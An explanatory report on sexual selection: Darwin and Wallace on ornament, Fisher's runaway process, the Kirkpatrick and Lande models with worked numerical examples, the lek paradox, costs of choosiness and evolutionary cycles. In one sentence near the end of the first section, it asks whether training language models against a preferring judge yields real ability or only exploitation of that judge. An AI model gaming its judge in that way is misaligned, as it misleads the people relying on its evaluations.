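# Sexual selection, runaway display and the evolution of costly, arbitrary traits

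## The puzzle of costly display and the concepts needed

Sexual selection is selection that arises from differences in success at gaining mates and fertilizations. Charles Darwin developed the idea to account for traits that seem to hinder survival. The standard example is the peacock's train, the long, eye-spotted feathers that only males grow and that they fan out and shake in front of females. Natural selection, which Darwin described in *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, preserves heritable variations that help an animal live and breed in its surroundings. Peahens live in the same surroundings as peacocks without a train, so if the feathers helped males feed or escape predators, females should have them too. If the feathers get in the male's way, natural selection should have shortened them long ago.

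Darwin had already sketched an answer, sexual selection, in the *Origin*, but the difficulty still bothered him. In an April 1860 letter, *To Asa Gray*, he admitted to the American botanist that he had got over his old worry about the eye, but the sight of a peacock's feather "makes me sick".

Darwin worked out the answer at length eleven years later in *The Descent of Man, and Selection in Relation to Sex* (1871). He argued that the most elegant plumage gives males no advantage in the ordinary struggle for life but helps them in rivalry with other males, so they leave more offspring to inherit their beauty. An ornament can spread this way even if it makes males more likely to die young. Suppose a long train halves a male's chance of living to breed, but surviving long-trained males get three mates each while surviving plain males get one. Long-trained males then get 50% more matings on average,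 even counting those that die early. Darwin recognised a limit, and Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, point to his remark that natural selection would stop males from acquiring characters that injured them too much. He also thought sexual selection was less rigorous than natural selection, since a losing male mates late or not at all but need not die.

An ornament or display is a trait or behaviour that raises mating success, usually at some cost to survival. *Darwin Versus Wallace* (Davis and Arnocky, 2022) collects results that fit poorly with the textbook account of the peacock's train as a costly ornament. The train does not appear to slow the peacock down, and its colours are rather inconspicuous to most mammals that hunt birds, because these mammals have two-colour vision. Neither result rules out other costs, such as the food needed to grow the feathers, but we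 cannot infer an ornament's cost from its size.

### Contests and choice

In the closing summary of *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin separated two kinds of sexual struggle. In a contest, males drive away or kill their rivals while the females stay passive. In mate choice, males compete to excite or charm the females, who pick the more agreeable partners. Contests favour weapons, such as the hook that grows on the male salmon's lower jaw in the breeding season. Darwin cited a fishery keeper who found about 300 dead salmon on the northern Tyne in June 1868, all but one of them male, and was convinced they had died fighting.

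Male salmon use their hooked jaws to fight rivals, so a biologist can explain the jaw without knowing anything about female salmon. A plume helps its bearer mate only if potential mates prefer it. Any account of ornament therefore also has to explain a preference, which here means a heritable tendency to mate more readily with bearers of a given ornament.

Both kinds of struggle can continue after mating. Lindsay, Andersson and colleagues (2019), in *Endless forms of sexual selection*, describe competition between the sperm of different males and a female's selection among sperm as the later counterparts of male contests and mate choice. They trace the usual roles, competing males and choosing females, to the difference in size between sperm and eggs, but stress that males often choose and females often compete. Most of the theory nonetheless deals with choosy females and ornamented males.

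### Darwin and Wallace on female taste

Darwin's evidence for female choice was circumstantial. Males display in front of females, and almost only in the breeding season, which would be odd if the display had no effect. The male Argus pheasant has wing plumes so large that they prevent flight, and he shows them off only in courtship. The shaded spots on these plumes look like balls lying in sockets. Darwin found a graded series from plain spots to these ornaments on the feathers of this one species, which showed at least that they could have evolved gradually. As evidence of preference itself, he gave an anecdote about some peahens that admired a pied peacock and, when kept away from him, refused every other male and produced no young that season.

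Darwin had much less to say about where the taste came from. He admitted he was astonished that birds, let alone fish and insects, should appreciate ornament, and supposed that exercise or habit had improved their taste over the generations, as he thought it improved ours. Penn and Számadó conclude that he took female preference for granted. *Coevolutionary aesthetics in human and biotic artworlds* gives him more credit, for seeing, without a clear idea of genetics, that ornament and taste advance together. Both judgements seem fair, because he recognised this connection but had no mechanism that would keep the taste changing.

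Alfred Russel Wallace, who had arrived at natural selection independently of Darwin, at first agreed with him about bright plumage but turned against the idea from about 1876, according to Davis and Arnocky. He allowed that a fine display might charm or excite a female, but he saw no proof that slight differences in display determined which male she chose. This is a good objection to the story of the peahens, because a few birds' preference for one strikingly coloured male is not evidence that females prefer slightly longer feathers, and gradual evolution requires a preference for such small differences. Wallace also denied that animals have an aesthetic sense, and attributed the human one to God. He therefore explained colouring by natural selection. Bright colours, he thought, reflected vigour and helped animals recognise their own species and intimidate predators, while dull colours hid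 the female from her enemies.

Darwin and Wallace disagreed about how inheritance could produce bright males and dull females. Wallace held that both sexes at first inherit new colours, and that predators then kill the bright females on the nest. Darwin replied by imagining a pigeon fancier who wants pale-blue cocks and slate-coloured hens, but whose birds pass on colour to both sexes alike. The fancier would have to mate his palest cocks with slaty hens every generation, and each cross would spoil the blue. If the paleness had appeared only in males from the start, the job would be easy. Darwin concluded that in nature, bright male colours had more often been limited to males from the start, though he allowed that the females of some species had become dull for protection.

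For about a century most biologists sided with Wallace or ignored the subject. Interest revived in the 1970s, according to Lindsay and colleagues, helped by the first demonstration of female choice in the wild. Biologists no longer seriously doubt that females choose, but they still dispute what the choice is for, and Wallace's ideas have become relevant again in that dispute. Lindsay and colleagues remark that the critics who used vigour to argue against female choice were close to the modern theory that females choose vigour.

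### How ornament and preference become linked

Darwin lacked genetics, but nearly all work on sexual selection since 1930 depends on a few genetic terms. Genetic variance is the part of the variation in a trait, such as tail length, that comes from genes whose effects parents pass on. Heritability is that part as a fraction of the total variation. If the heritability of tail length is 0.4, and cocks with tails 10 centimetres longer than average mate with hens at random, their sons' tails will be about 2 centimetres longer than average. This is 0.4 of the fathers' excess, halved because a father supplies half the genes. If heritability were zero, the sons would have average tails, and the hens' choice of mates would not change tail length in the next generation.

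A hen also inherits genes for the male's tail, though she does not show their effects. Darwin understood that hens can pass on male traits. He reasoned that if a hen of Soemmerring's pheasant, whose males have tails 37 inches long, mated with a common pheasant, her sons would have much longer tails than common pheasant males. So one bird can carry both the genes for an ornament and the genes for liking it, and mate choice tends to bring the two together.

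Suppose, for example, that each bird in a population has one copy of each of two genes. The tail gene has a long and a short version and is expressed only in males. The taste gene has a choosy and an indifferent version and is expressed only in females. Half the birds carry the long version and half carry the choosy version, and at the start, birds with the long version are no more likely than others to carry the choosy one. Choosy females mate only with long-tailed males, indifferent females mate at random, and all females raise the same number of chicks. A chick is equally likely to inherit each gene from its mother or its father.

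Now consider a choosy hen's chick. If its tail gene comes from the father, it is certainly the long version, and if from the mother, it is long half the time, which makes three chances in four. By the same reasoning it has three chances in four of carrying the choosy version. For an indifferent hen's chick the chances are one half for the long tail and one quarter for choosiness. The expected numbers are these:

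| | Choosy and long | Choosy only | Long only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 chicks of choosy hens | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 16 chicks of indifferent hens | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| All 32 chicks | 11 | 5 | 9 | 7 |

Of the 16 chicks with the choosy version, 11 also carry the long tail, compared with only 9 of the 16 without it. This non-random association between gene variants at different places in the genome is called linkage disequilibrium. The name is misleading because the genes need not be physically linked. Kuijper, Pen and Weissing (2012) note in *A Guide to Sexual Selection Theory* that the association forms even if the genes are on different chromosomes. For traits that vary by degree and depend on many genes, biologists use the term genetic covariance, which means how much the genes for two traits tend to be inherited together.

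The association lets selection on one trait change another. If only long-tailed cocks bred in the next generation, 11 in 20 of the fathers would carry the choosy version, compared with 10 in 20 of all the chicks, even though the preference had not helped any hen live longer or lay more eggs. Biologists call this indirect selection, and the English geneticist Ronald Fisher saw that it could make preference and ornament drive each other's evolution.

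### What a chooser gains, and why an ornament exists

Choosing among males takes time, exposes a female to predators and may leave her without a mate, so biologists have looked for benefits that offset these disadvantages. Direct benefits, such as food, a safe territory or a father's care, improve the female's own survival or fertility, or help her young by means other than genes. Indirect benefits come through the genes her offspring inherit from their father, which may make them healthier, make her sons more attractive, or combine well with her own genes.

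Kuijper and colleagues think theorists have neglected direct benefits because they look like the easy case. A male who would make an excellent father may attract so many females that each brood gets little of his care. A female who reads his display correctly could therefore get less help than one who chose a duller male.

Three main explanations compete to account for any particular ornament:

- It is arbitrary, telling the chooser nothing about its bearer except that he is attractive, and it persists because attractive fathers have attractive sons.
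- It signals quality, so that a female who prefers it gets a healthier mate, a better father or better genes for her young.
- It exploits a sensory bias, a responsiveness that evolved for some other reason, such as finding food, and that males with the right colour or sound happen to trigger.

The obvious weakness of the quality explanation is that a poor-quality male would benefit from faking the signal. The best-known defence is the handicap principle, the claim that a display is honest because it is costly, and more costly for poor-quality bearers.

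Sensory bias can explain why females had any preference to begin with, which Fisher's argument does not. In computer models that Kuijper and colleagues review, evolving neural networks that imitate a simple sensory system often come to favour certain mates, such as symmetrical ones, as a by-product. Learning can have a similar effect. An animal that has learned to tell two stimuli apart may respond most strongly to one more extreme than any it met in training, so a hen that has learned to recognise cocks by their longer tails might respond best to a tail longer than any she has seen. Lindsay and colleagues call all such cases receiver bias. They argue that such a bias can both start and drive the exaggeration of an ornament without a genetic link between ornament and preference, and that it may therefore be the right null model, the explanation to assume until evidence requires another.

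The ornithologist Richard Prum has proposed a different null model, in which ornament and preference evolve together through their genetic association and natural selection does not act on the preference. The choice of null model affects how a biologist should interpret finding no relation between a male's plumage and his health. If quality signalling is the default, she has learned little, because she may have measured the wrong aspect of health. Under either of the other defaults, she should expect this result.

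The sensory bias explanation is also incomplete. A preference that began as a by-product may lead females to poor mates, and selection should then weaken it, but Kuijper and colleagues consider it an open question whether such preferences always decay. The three explanations are also compatible. A sensory bias could start the evolution of an ornament, the association with preference could enlarge it, and by then only well-fed males might be able to grow it.

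### Arms races and the lek paradox

People often call sexual display an arms race, but the term can describe different processes. One is competition between rivals. When every male salmon has a hooked jaw, the hook no longer gives any of them an edge, and only a bigger one will. Another is escalation between ornament and preference. Where males gain by looking better than they are, Penn and Számadó expect deception to start an escalation in which females grow harder to impress as males grow more impressive. But escalation can also happen without conflict, as in the example of the 32 chicks, where ornament and preference reinforce each other and nobody is deceived.

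The two sexes can also enter a more direct evolutionary arms race. Sexual conflict exists when the same trait or decision cannot be best for both the male and the female, as when mating again would benefit him and harm her. If a gene helps males achieve the result that is best for them, selection then favours genes in females that resist its effect. According to Kuijper and colleagues, such arms races often oscillate endlessly.

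If females keep choosing the same trait, their choice should use up the genetic variation that makes choosing worthwhile. This puzzle is called the lek paradox, after leks, the display grounds where males gather and females come to pick one. In the flock above, the long-tail version rose from half the birds to 20 of the 32 chicks in a single generation. If nothing opposes it, every bird will soon carry it, all the cocks will look alike, and a hen will gain nothing by being choosy. The same should happen to genes for health if females keep choosing the healthiest males. The paradox applies only to indirect benefits, because a good territory is worth having even if its owner's genes are no better than his neighbour's.

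Females on leks still choose among males, and Davis and Arnocky report considerable genetic variance in the display traits that this choice acts on. Something must replace the variation as fast as choice removes it. New mutations are one candidate, and parasites are another because their evolution keeps changing which genes make a male healthy.

Selection by a chooser also happens outside biology. Engineers train some programs by having them compete against copies of themselves, and train language models by rewarding whichever output a judge prefers. It is an open question whether this produces generally useful ability or only display and exploitation of the judge. Mathematics, breeding experiments, fossils, human studies and simulations each address a different part of the problem and have different weaknesses, so this report covers them one at a time, beginning with the mathematics.

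## Mathematical models of preference and ornament evolving together

Darwin had left open the question of where the taste for ornament comes from, and Fisher started there. In a 1915 paper on sexual preference, he addressed Wallace's objection that nobody had shown that hens choose the finest cocks. Fisher thought the objection weak because nobody can know why a wild bird prefers one suitor to another, and because nobody had satisfactorily explained, without female choice, the ornaments or the care males take in showing them off. He proposed treating a preference like any other heritable character, which spreads if the animals that have it leave more descendants.

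He developed the argument in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), and Memorial University's *Runaway Sexual Selection* reprints the central passage in abridged form. With tail length as the ornament, it goes like this:

1. Males differ in tail length, and at first the longer-tailed males also happen to survive better. Females who notice the difference and prefer long tails have fitter young, so the preference spreads. They need no sense of beauty for this.
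2. Once enough females have the preference, a long tail also wins mates. Tails keep growing past the best length for survival, as long as the gain in mates outweighs the loss.
3. While long tails have this net advantage, a stronger preference has one too, because a choosy female has long-tailed sons who attract many mates. Ornament and preference therefore "advance together", and Fisher expected their growth to be exponential.
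4. Growth stops when the survival cost cancels the mating advantage. It may stop sooner if so many males die that the preference no longer brings much benefit, presumably because even a plain male can then find plenty of mates.

In Fisher's theory, the process can continue after the advantage that started the preference disappears, so it can produce an ornament that doesn't indicate its bearer's health.

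The claim of exponential growth is the weak point, because two traits can increase together and still slow down, and a verbal argument cannot establish whether they will. According to Kuijper and colleagues, biologists remained sceptical for decades about a verbal theory that drew large conclusions from a statistical association. Fisher's last student, Peter O'Donald, studied the process formally in 1962, but *How Soon Hath Time… A History of Two "Seminal" Publications* finds little sign that students of animal behaviour took notice before the 1970s.

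Fisher had written down a simple model in correspondence with Charles Galton Darwin, a physicist and grandson of the naturalist. Henshaw and Jones (2020), in *Fisher's lost model of runaway sexual selection*, recovered it and found inconsistencies that make his numerical conclusions wrong. They corrected the model and solved it using numerical techniques unavailable to Fisher. The corrected version produces a runaway, but not always. Depending on the parameters, ornament and preference may grow until selection has used up the genetic variance, grow exponentially while the variance stays constant, or grow faster than exponentially as the variance increases. Fisher's assumptions can therefore produce exponential growth, but he had not shown that they do so in general.

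### Kirkpatrick's two-gene model

Mark Kirkpatrick's 1982 model is the textbook version. It has the same genetics as the earlier 32-chick example, with one ornament gene and one preference gene. Let *t* be the fraction of newborns with the ornament version and *p* the fraction with the preference version.

In Kirkpatrick's model, choosy females prefer ornamented males but sometimes accept plain ones. In the earlier example, choosy hens refused plain cocks outright, so ornamented males got at least half the matings however many of them died young. Suppose the ornament cuts a male's chance of surviving to breed by 20%, and a choosy female is three times as likely to accept an ornamented male as a plain one. Indifferent females mate at random, every female eventually mates, and choosing doesn't affect a female's survival or fertility.

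When the ornament is very rare, a surviving ornamented male gets three times as many matings as a plain male from choosy females and the same number from indifferent females. On average, he gets 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, times as many matings as a plain male. Ornamented males survive only 80% as often as plain males, so they break even when 0.8(1 + 2*p*) = 1, which gives *p* = 0.125.

When nearly every male has the ornament, a rare plain male gets a third as many matings as his rivals from choosy females and equally many from the rest. His average mating success is therefore *p*/3 + (1 − *p*), or 1 − 2*p*/3, times theirs. His better survival makes up for this when 1 − 2*p*/3 = 0.8, so *p* = 0.30.

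For the cases in between, we have to count the adult males. Out of every newborn male, on average, 0.8*t* ornamented and 1 − *t* plain males survive, which is 1 − 0.2*t* in all. If a plain male has an attractiveness of 1 to a choosy female and an ornamented male has 3, the average attractiveness of the survivors is

N = (1 + 1.4*t*) / (1 − 0.2*t*).

An adult ornamented male's matings are then proportional to 3*p*/N + (1 − *p*), and a plain male's to *p*/N + (1 − *p*). The ornament neither spreads nor declines when newborn males of both types can expect equal success:

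0.8[3*p*/N + (1 − *p*)] = *p*/N + (1 − *p*).

Collecting terms gives 7*p*/N = 1 − *p*, or *p* = N/(N + 7). Putting in the value of N leaves a straight line:

*p* = 0.125 + 0.175*t*.

For any survival cost *s* and preference strength *a*, Kuijper and colleagues derive *p* = *s*[1 + (*a*(1 − *s*) − 1)*t*] / [(1 − *s*)(*a* − 1)]. The line slopes upward in this example because ornamented males compete more with each other for the same choosy females as they become common, so more choosy females are needed to offset the ornament's survival cost.

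The ornament spreads above the line and declines below it. In a population where 30% of newborns have the ornament version, the line lies at *p* = 0.1775. If 19% have the preference version, 1,000 newborn males yield 240 ornamented and 700 plain adults, and the ornamented ones father 30.3% of the next generation, so the ornament gains slightly. The table shows where populations with different amounts of preference end up if the two genes are on different chromosomes and start with no association.

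| Preference at the start | Ornament at the start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | The ornament disappears |
| 16.5% | 30% | Ornament falls to about 16%, preference to about 15% |
| 19% | 30% | Ornament rises to about 44%, preference to about 20% |
| 35% | 30% | Every male has the ornament |

The preference changes in these populations only through indirect selection. The model has one equation for each gene:

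Δ*t* = ½*t*(1 − *t*)A

Δ*p* = ½DA

Here Δ is the change in one generation, A is the net selection on the ornament, and D is the linkage disequilibrium between the preference and ornament alleles. The preference does not change if D is zero, and rises or falls with the ornament if D is positive.

Dividing one equation by the other gives Δ*p*/Δ*t* = D/[*t*(1 − *t*)]. In the population that started at 19%, this ratio is roughly 0.09, so the preference rises by about one percentage point when the ornament gains ten. The preference needed to sustain the ornament rises by 1.75 points for the same ten-point gain. The needed level therefore eventually equals the actual level, and the population stops changing on the line after a few hundred generations.

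### Lande's equations and the condition for runaway

Tails and tastes mostly vary by degree, and Russell Lande had published a model for this case a year before Kirkpatrick, in 1981. In Lande's model *t* is the average size of the ornament and *p* the average strength of the preference. Kuijper and colleagues write the changes per generation as

Δ*t* = ½G_tβ_t

Δ*p* = ½G_tpβ_t

G_t is the genetic variance of the ornament, G_tp is the genetic covariance between ornament and preference, and β_t is the net selection on the ornament. The factor ½ appears because each trait shows in only one sex. These equations have the same structure as Kirkpatrick's, with the covariance in place of D.

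To find β_t, suppose that natural selection favours a tail of length θ and that survival falls off on either side of it. Suppose also that each extra centimetre multiplies a male's attractiveness by the same factor, and let *p* be the natural logarithm of that factor. Then, if selection is weak,

β_t = *p* − (*t* − θ)/ω²,

where a larger ω means that natural selection is more lenient about long tails. Setting β_t to zero gives another line of equilibria, *p* = (*t* − θ)/ω², with slope 1/ω².

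Whether runaway occurs depends on how two slopes compare. Dividing Lande's second equation by his first shows that the preference changes by G_tp/G_t for each centimetre of change in the tail. In a population just above the line, females prefer long tails slightly more than is needed to offset the harm to survival, so tails grow. Each added centimetre raises the preference needed for balance by 1/ω² and the actual preference by G_tp/G_t. If G_tp/G_t is smaller than 1/ω², the population settles back on the line. Runaway occurs if it is larger, because the gap then widens, selection for longer tails gets stronger, and both traits move away from equilibrium at growing speed.

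For example, suppose the best tail length for survival is 20 cm, ω² is 20 cm² and G_t is 4 cm². The slope of the line is then 0.05 per centimetre, and a population with 30 cm tails is in equilibrium at *p* = 0.5. If chance raises *p* to 0.6, β_t becomes 0.1. The table compares a covariance of 0.1 (G_tp/G_t = 0.025) with one of 0.3 (G_tp/G_t = 0.075).

| Generations after the disturbance | Tail and preference, G_tp = 0.1 | Tail and preference, G_tp = 0.3 |
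|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 cm, 0.60 | 30.0 cm, 0.60 |
| 10 | 31.6 cm, 0.64 | 32.5 cm, 0.79 |
| 50 | 33.7 cm, 0.69 | 71.9 cm, 3.74 |
| 100 | 34.0 cm, 0.70 | 552 cm, 39.8 |

With the smaller covariance, β_t shrinks by 5% a generation and the population reaches a new equilibrium at 34 cm. With the larger one, β_t grows by 5% a generation. The calculation gives an unrealistic tail length of five and a half metres because it keeps variance and covariance constant and assumes that survival keeps falling in the same way however long the tail gets. It is therefore a guide to whether a population leaves the line, but a poor guide to where it stops.

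Runaway can also go in the other direction. If the chance event had lowered *p* to 0.4, the larger covariance would have eventually shortened tails below the 20 cm that is best for survival, and females would have come to prefer short ones.

How often real populations would meet Lande's condition depends on the covariance that mating itself creates. *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating* simulated populations for 10,000 generations and checked the resulting genetic variances and correlations against the condition. Under one of its rules for how females choose, no run met the condition in any generation checked. This result covers only one rule, but it fits Kuijper and colleagues' remark that runaway requires a very large covariance.

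Lande and Arnold (1985) added a female version of the ornament to the model, with natural selection acting on it. They found that the line of equilibria for male ornament and female preference did not change and that runaway could still occur, even though selection on the female ornament might be expected to restrain it.

### What "arbitrary" means, and why drift is not runaway

The ornament in these models is arbitrary. The equations would be the same for a tail, a croak or a bald patch, and the ornament's effect on survival does not make it informative. In Kirkpatrick's model, it reduces survival by 20% in vigorous and sickly males alike, so a female who picks an ornamented mate learns nothing about his vigour.

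At equilibrium, a female who prefers ornamented males does not even gain through attractive sons. On the line in the example, ornamented males who survive get 25% more matings than plain ones, but they are only 80% as likely to survive, so the two effects cancel (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Attractive sons are an advantage only while the ornament is spreading. Once every male has it, males still suffer the 20% loss of survival, although the ornament no longer distinguishes them from one another.

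The outcome also depends on history. Two islands with the same predators and the same strength of preference could start with 16.5% and 19% of females choosy and end up with 16% and 44% of males ornamented. Chance can then shift either population. If a storm happens to kill more choosy females than indifferent ones, selection brings the population back to the line, but to a different point on it. Kuijper and colleagues therefore call the individual equilibria neutrally stable. Over many generations, such accidents add up to genetic drift along the line.

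Populations can evolve very different ornaments either by drifting along a stable line or through runaway. Drift has no preferred direction and does not speed up, and selection returns the population to the line if it moves away. In runaway, selection drives the population away from the line, faster every generation. Different ornaments in neighbouring populations are therefore not evidence of runaway in particular. The usual terms do not separate the two processes clearly. Even Kuijper and colleagues define the Fisher process as leading to self-reinforced runaway, although the equations they present give a stable line in most cases.

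### A preference gene that favours its own copies

A preference can spread without helping the females who have it. Veller, Muralidhar and Haig (2020), in *On the logic of Fisherian sexual selection*, explain this by comparing the preference gene to a "greenbeard" gene, a hypothetical gene that gives its bearers green beards and makes them help others with green beards. The greenbeard gene spreads because the individuals who receive help also carry it.

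In Fisher's process the ornament works as the green beard. Of the 20 long-tailed chicks in the earlier example, 11 carried the choosy version of the taste gene, compared with 5 of the 12 others. A female who favours a long-tailed male is therefore more likely than not to give extra matings to a male carrying a copy of her own preference gene, even if she does not benefit.

Kirkpatrick's animals have one set of genes, but most animals are diploid, meaning that they have two, one from each parent. Veller and colleagues point out that an ornamented diploid male can carry the preference gene in two ways:

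- He may have the ornament gene from his father and the preference gene from his mother. Such males are common because choosy mothers tend to mate with ornamented fathers. Veller and colleagues call this the trans channel.
- He may have received both genes from the same parent. This becomes more common when a parent who carries the two genes on opposite sets reshuffles them into the same egg or sperm. They call this the cis channel.

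To separate the two, they ran simulations that removed the cis association every generation by rearranging the genes within animals, without changing which animals carried which genes. The preference still spread in the diploid population, though more slowly, but it stopped spreading in a population with single sets of genes. The two associations contributed about equally when the genes reshuffled freely, as genes on different chromosomes do. When the genes lay very close together, the trans association was up to 300 times as strong.

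Close linkage between the preference and ornament genes slows the Fisher process if the genes start unassociated, although one might expect it to help by holding them together. Close linkage reduces recombination, which separates the genes in some animals but brings them together in others. Animals of the second kind are more common at first because mate choice has just produced them.

The diploid simulations also qualify Kirkpatrick's result. Veller and colleagues used the same 20% cost, gave females with two copies of the preference gene a threefold preference, and started the ornament gene at 5%. The ornament gene spread when the preference gene started at 25% but disappeared when it started at 15%, which would have been enough in the one-copy model. The diploid threshold is higher, close to 17% for a very rare ornament, because nearly all carriers of a rare gene have only one copy, and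 one copy has a weaker effect than two in these simulations.

Most versions of the diploid model have no stable line of equilibria with both gene versions present. In the simulations the ornament soon became universal or vanished, and the preference then stopped changing because males no longer differed in the ornament. When Veller and colleagues let the ornament gene mutate back and forth at a rate of 1% per replication, the preference spread through the population over thousands of generations. That rate is very high for a single gene, but it is more plausible as a stand-in for an ornament that many genes affect, which is closer to Lande's model.

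### Should this be the null model of mate choice?

Richard Prum argues that biologists should assume the Lande and Kirkpatrick mechanism until they have evidence for something more, mainly because it requires so little. Ornament and preference must both vary genetically, and females must act on their preferences. Theories in which females choose healthy mates or good fathers have the same requirements, so, as Davis and Arnocky note, they also produce a genetic association between ornament and preference. These theories add an advantage of choosing to the Fisher process, and Prum wants their supporters to show that the addition is necessary. Otherwise, he argues, supporters can explain away any negative result.

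This demand is reasonable, but it does not make the null model true. A study of a dozen birds will rarely find a relation between plumage and health even if one exists, so failing to find one is poor evidence that the plumage is arbitrary. A genetic correlation between ornament and preference does not settle the matter either, because both sides expect one.

Lande's model also has difficulty explaining the size of ornaments, because it allows tails to become too short as easily as too long. Tazzyman, Iwasa and Pomiankowski (2013), in *Signaling efficacy drives the evolution of larger sexual ornaments by sexual selection*, searched the literature on mate choice experiments for reduced ornaments. Some traits, such as colours, scents and structures that exist only because of sexual selection, cannot shrink below their natural optimum. But of the many bodily traits that could have become smaller,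 they found very few that had. They explain this by arguing that larger ornaments work better as signals. If so, the null model lacks something that determines the direction of evolution. It could still be right that ornaments carry no information about male quality, because a long tail may be easy to notice without indicating anything about the male's health.

*Sexual selection by the handicap mechanism* also takes the Fisher process as its null model and shows how easily another force can override it. On a stable line of equilibria, the Fisher process exerts no net selection on preference. If ornamented males also differ in something that matters to females, in this case how much they invest as fathers, that difference determines which way the population moves along the line. Even a weak benefit could have a large effect over time, since the Fisher process does not oppose it there.

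Prum's null model also leaves out the costs of choosing. In *Runaway sexual selection when female preferences are directly selected*, Hall, Kirkpatrick and West (2000) found that direct selection on the preference makes runaway less likely, though it remains possible if females with strong preferences end up with sufficiently ornamented mates. By contrast, according to Kuijper and colleagues, even the slightest cost of choosing eliminates the stable line in the basic models, leaving a single equilibrium at which females do not choose and males have no costly ornament.

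## Mathematical models of what limits or spreads the runaway

To see why even a slight cost of choosing eliminates the stable line, add it to Lande's equations. Let G_p be the genetic variance of the preference and β_p the direct selection on it:

Δ*t* = ½(G_tβ_t + G_tpβ_p)

Δ*p* = ½(G_tpβ_t + G_pβ_p)

Unless tail length and preference are perfectly correlated genetically, both stop changing only when direct selection on tail length (β_t) and on preference (β_p) are both zero. Every point on Lande's line has β_t = 0. But if stronger preferences reduce female fitness more, β_p is zero only where females have no preference, and β_t is then zero only at the tail length that is best for survival. The line therefore shrinks to a single point, where males have no ornament and females do not choose.

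The size of the cost affects only how fast the population reaches its endpoint. On the line, a choosy mother gains nothing through her sons to offset even a tiny cost. Take the earlier flock with 30 cm tails, a preference of 0.5 and a covariance of 0.1, and let G_p be 0.04. If a preference of 0.5 reduces a female's offspring by 1%, and this cost rises with the square of the preference, tails shrink to 25 cm in about 240 generations and to 20.5 cm in 1,000. Tazzyman and colleagues found the same two phases in their model, a fast approach to the line and then a slow decline along it.

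Mead and Arnold (2004), in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*, report that interest in such models faded when costs seemed to rule out rapid exaggeration. But it is not obvious that a preference must be costly. Searching for males costs a female something, but preferring one male to another once she has met both may cost nothing. Henshaw, Fromhage and Jones (2022) separated searching from preference in a simulation, and every type of ornament they included evolved, including Fisher's.

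### Mutation that degrades the ornament

Pomiankowski, Iwasa and Nee showed in 1991 that Fisher's process can maintain a costly preference if mutation tends to make the ornament smaller. This assumption is reasonable for an elaborate structure that depends on many genes, because a random change is more likely to spoil it than improve it.

Suppose mutation shortens the average tail by *u* centimetres a generation. Tails stay the same length only if selection lengthens them equally fast, so β_t must remain above zero. Long-tailed males then continue to leave more offspring than average, and choosy females continue to benefit through their sons. This benefit can pay for the cost of choosing. If a preference *p* costs a female a fraction *bp*² of her offspring, the equations balance at

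*p* = G_tp*u* / [*b*(G_tG_p − G_tp²)].

In the example, *b* is 0.04, and a mutational loss of 0.3 mm a generation holds the preference at 0.5 and the tail at 29.7 cm. Doubling the cost would halve the preference, so mutation maintains the preference only if it is strong enough relative to the cost.

Tazzyman and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 1991 model, point out a gap in this explanation. Mutation may well tend to shrink an exaggerated tail, but there is no obvious reason why it would tend to shrink a tail of the best length for survival. Biased mutation can therefore explain why a costly preference persists, but not why the ornament grew in the first place.

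### Endless cycles

In 1995 Iwasa and Pomiankowski found that ornament and preference can also keep changing forever. In their model, this happens only if choosing reduces the chooser's fitness and the ornament lowers survival only slightly near the natural optimum but steeply further out.

To see why this produces cycles, replace the straight line of the earlier example with a curve on which the preference needed to balance a tail of length *t* is (*t* − 20)³/3,000. A 22 cm tail now needs a preference of less than 0.003, and a 30 cm tail needs 0.33. The curve is nearly flat around 20 cm and steep further out. With a covariance of 0.1, Lande's condition for runaway holds within 5 cm of the optimum and fails beyond that. The population then goes through these stages:

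1. At 30 cm the population is on the steep, stable part of the curve. The cost of choosing slowly reduces the preference, and tails shrink with it.
2. At 25 cm the curve becomes unstable and a runaway starts in reverse. Tails shorten quickly, pass 20 cm and stop near 10 cm, by which time females prefer short tails.
3. The cost of choosing now wears down the preference for short tails. At 15 cm the population becomes unstable again, and tails run away to about 30 cm.

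With the same cost of choosing as before, each half of the cycle takes somewhat under 1,000 generations.

Mead and Arnold report that theorists have since found cycles in models of good genes and of sexual conflict, in some cases without the unusual survival curve. They suggest that cycling might explain the varied ornaments of newts, jumping spiders and lekking birds. Following populations to see whether their ornaments grow and shrink would test this directly, but that is hard if a cycle takes centuries. Geographical variation is weaker evidence, since drift along a stable line also produces it.

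The simple cycle above also predicts that males will have undersized ornaments half of the time. In Tazzyman and colleagues' survey, however, 34 of the 40 preferences for bodily traits were clearly for larger traits. A realistic model of cycles would need some asymmetry, such as biased mutation or the greater visibility of large ornaments.

### How strong is indirect selection?

An arbitrary ornament gives a choosy female no advantage at equilibrium unless something like mutation keeps the ornament below its balance point. The advantage can also persist if ornamented males have genes for higher survival or fertility, but it may be too small to matter.

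Kirkpatrick and Barton (1997), in *The strength of indirect selection on female mating preferences*, derived a formula for this advantage. It gives the change in the average preference per generation, measured in standard deviations of the preference:

Δ_I = ½ρ r_TW h_T h_P² √G_W

Here ρ is the correlation between a female's preference and her mate's ornament, and r_TW is the genetic correlation between ornament and fitness. The heritabilities of ornament and preference are h_T² and h_P², and G_W is the genetic variance in relative fitness. Mate choice creates a genetic correlation of about ½ρh_Th_P between preference and ornament. Multiplying this by r_TW gives the correlation between preference and fitness, and multiplying again by h_P√G_W gives the response to selection.

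Kirkpatrick and Barton set both ρ and r_TW to 1, their highest possible value, and took the other quantities from published estimates. They concluded that Δ_I is unlikely to exceed 0.035, which means a preference would probably move by no more than about 3.5% of a standard deviation per generation. Heritabilities of one half and a genetic standard deviation in fitness of 20%, for example, give this figure. If ρ and r_TW were each 0.3, the result would be eleven times smaller. They called the force "weak in absolute terms" and suggested that direct selection on preferences may often matter more, though they wanted more data before deciding.

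By the standard of measured evolutionary rates, however, 3.5% per generation is fast. Fry (2022), in *A reexamination of theoretical arguments…*, accepted the formula but disputed the comparison. Kirkpatrick and Barton had cited evolutionary rates as evidence that direct selection can move a trait more than ten times as fast. Fry converted the average rates from one of their sources to the same units:

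| Case | Standard deviations per generation |
|---|---|
| Kirkpatrick and Barton's upper limit for indirect selection | 0.035 |
| Mammals colonising new places in the last 300 years | 0.015 |
| Mammals since the Pleistocene ice ages | 0.00015 |
| Older fossil vertebrates and invertebrates | less than 0.00001 |

Even a force one-hundredth of the upper limit would change a preference faster than the average mammal trait has changed since the ice ages.

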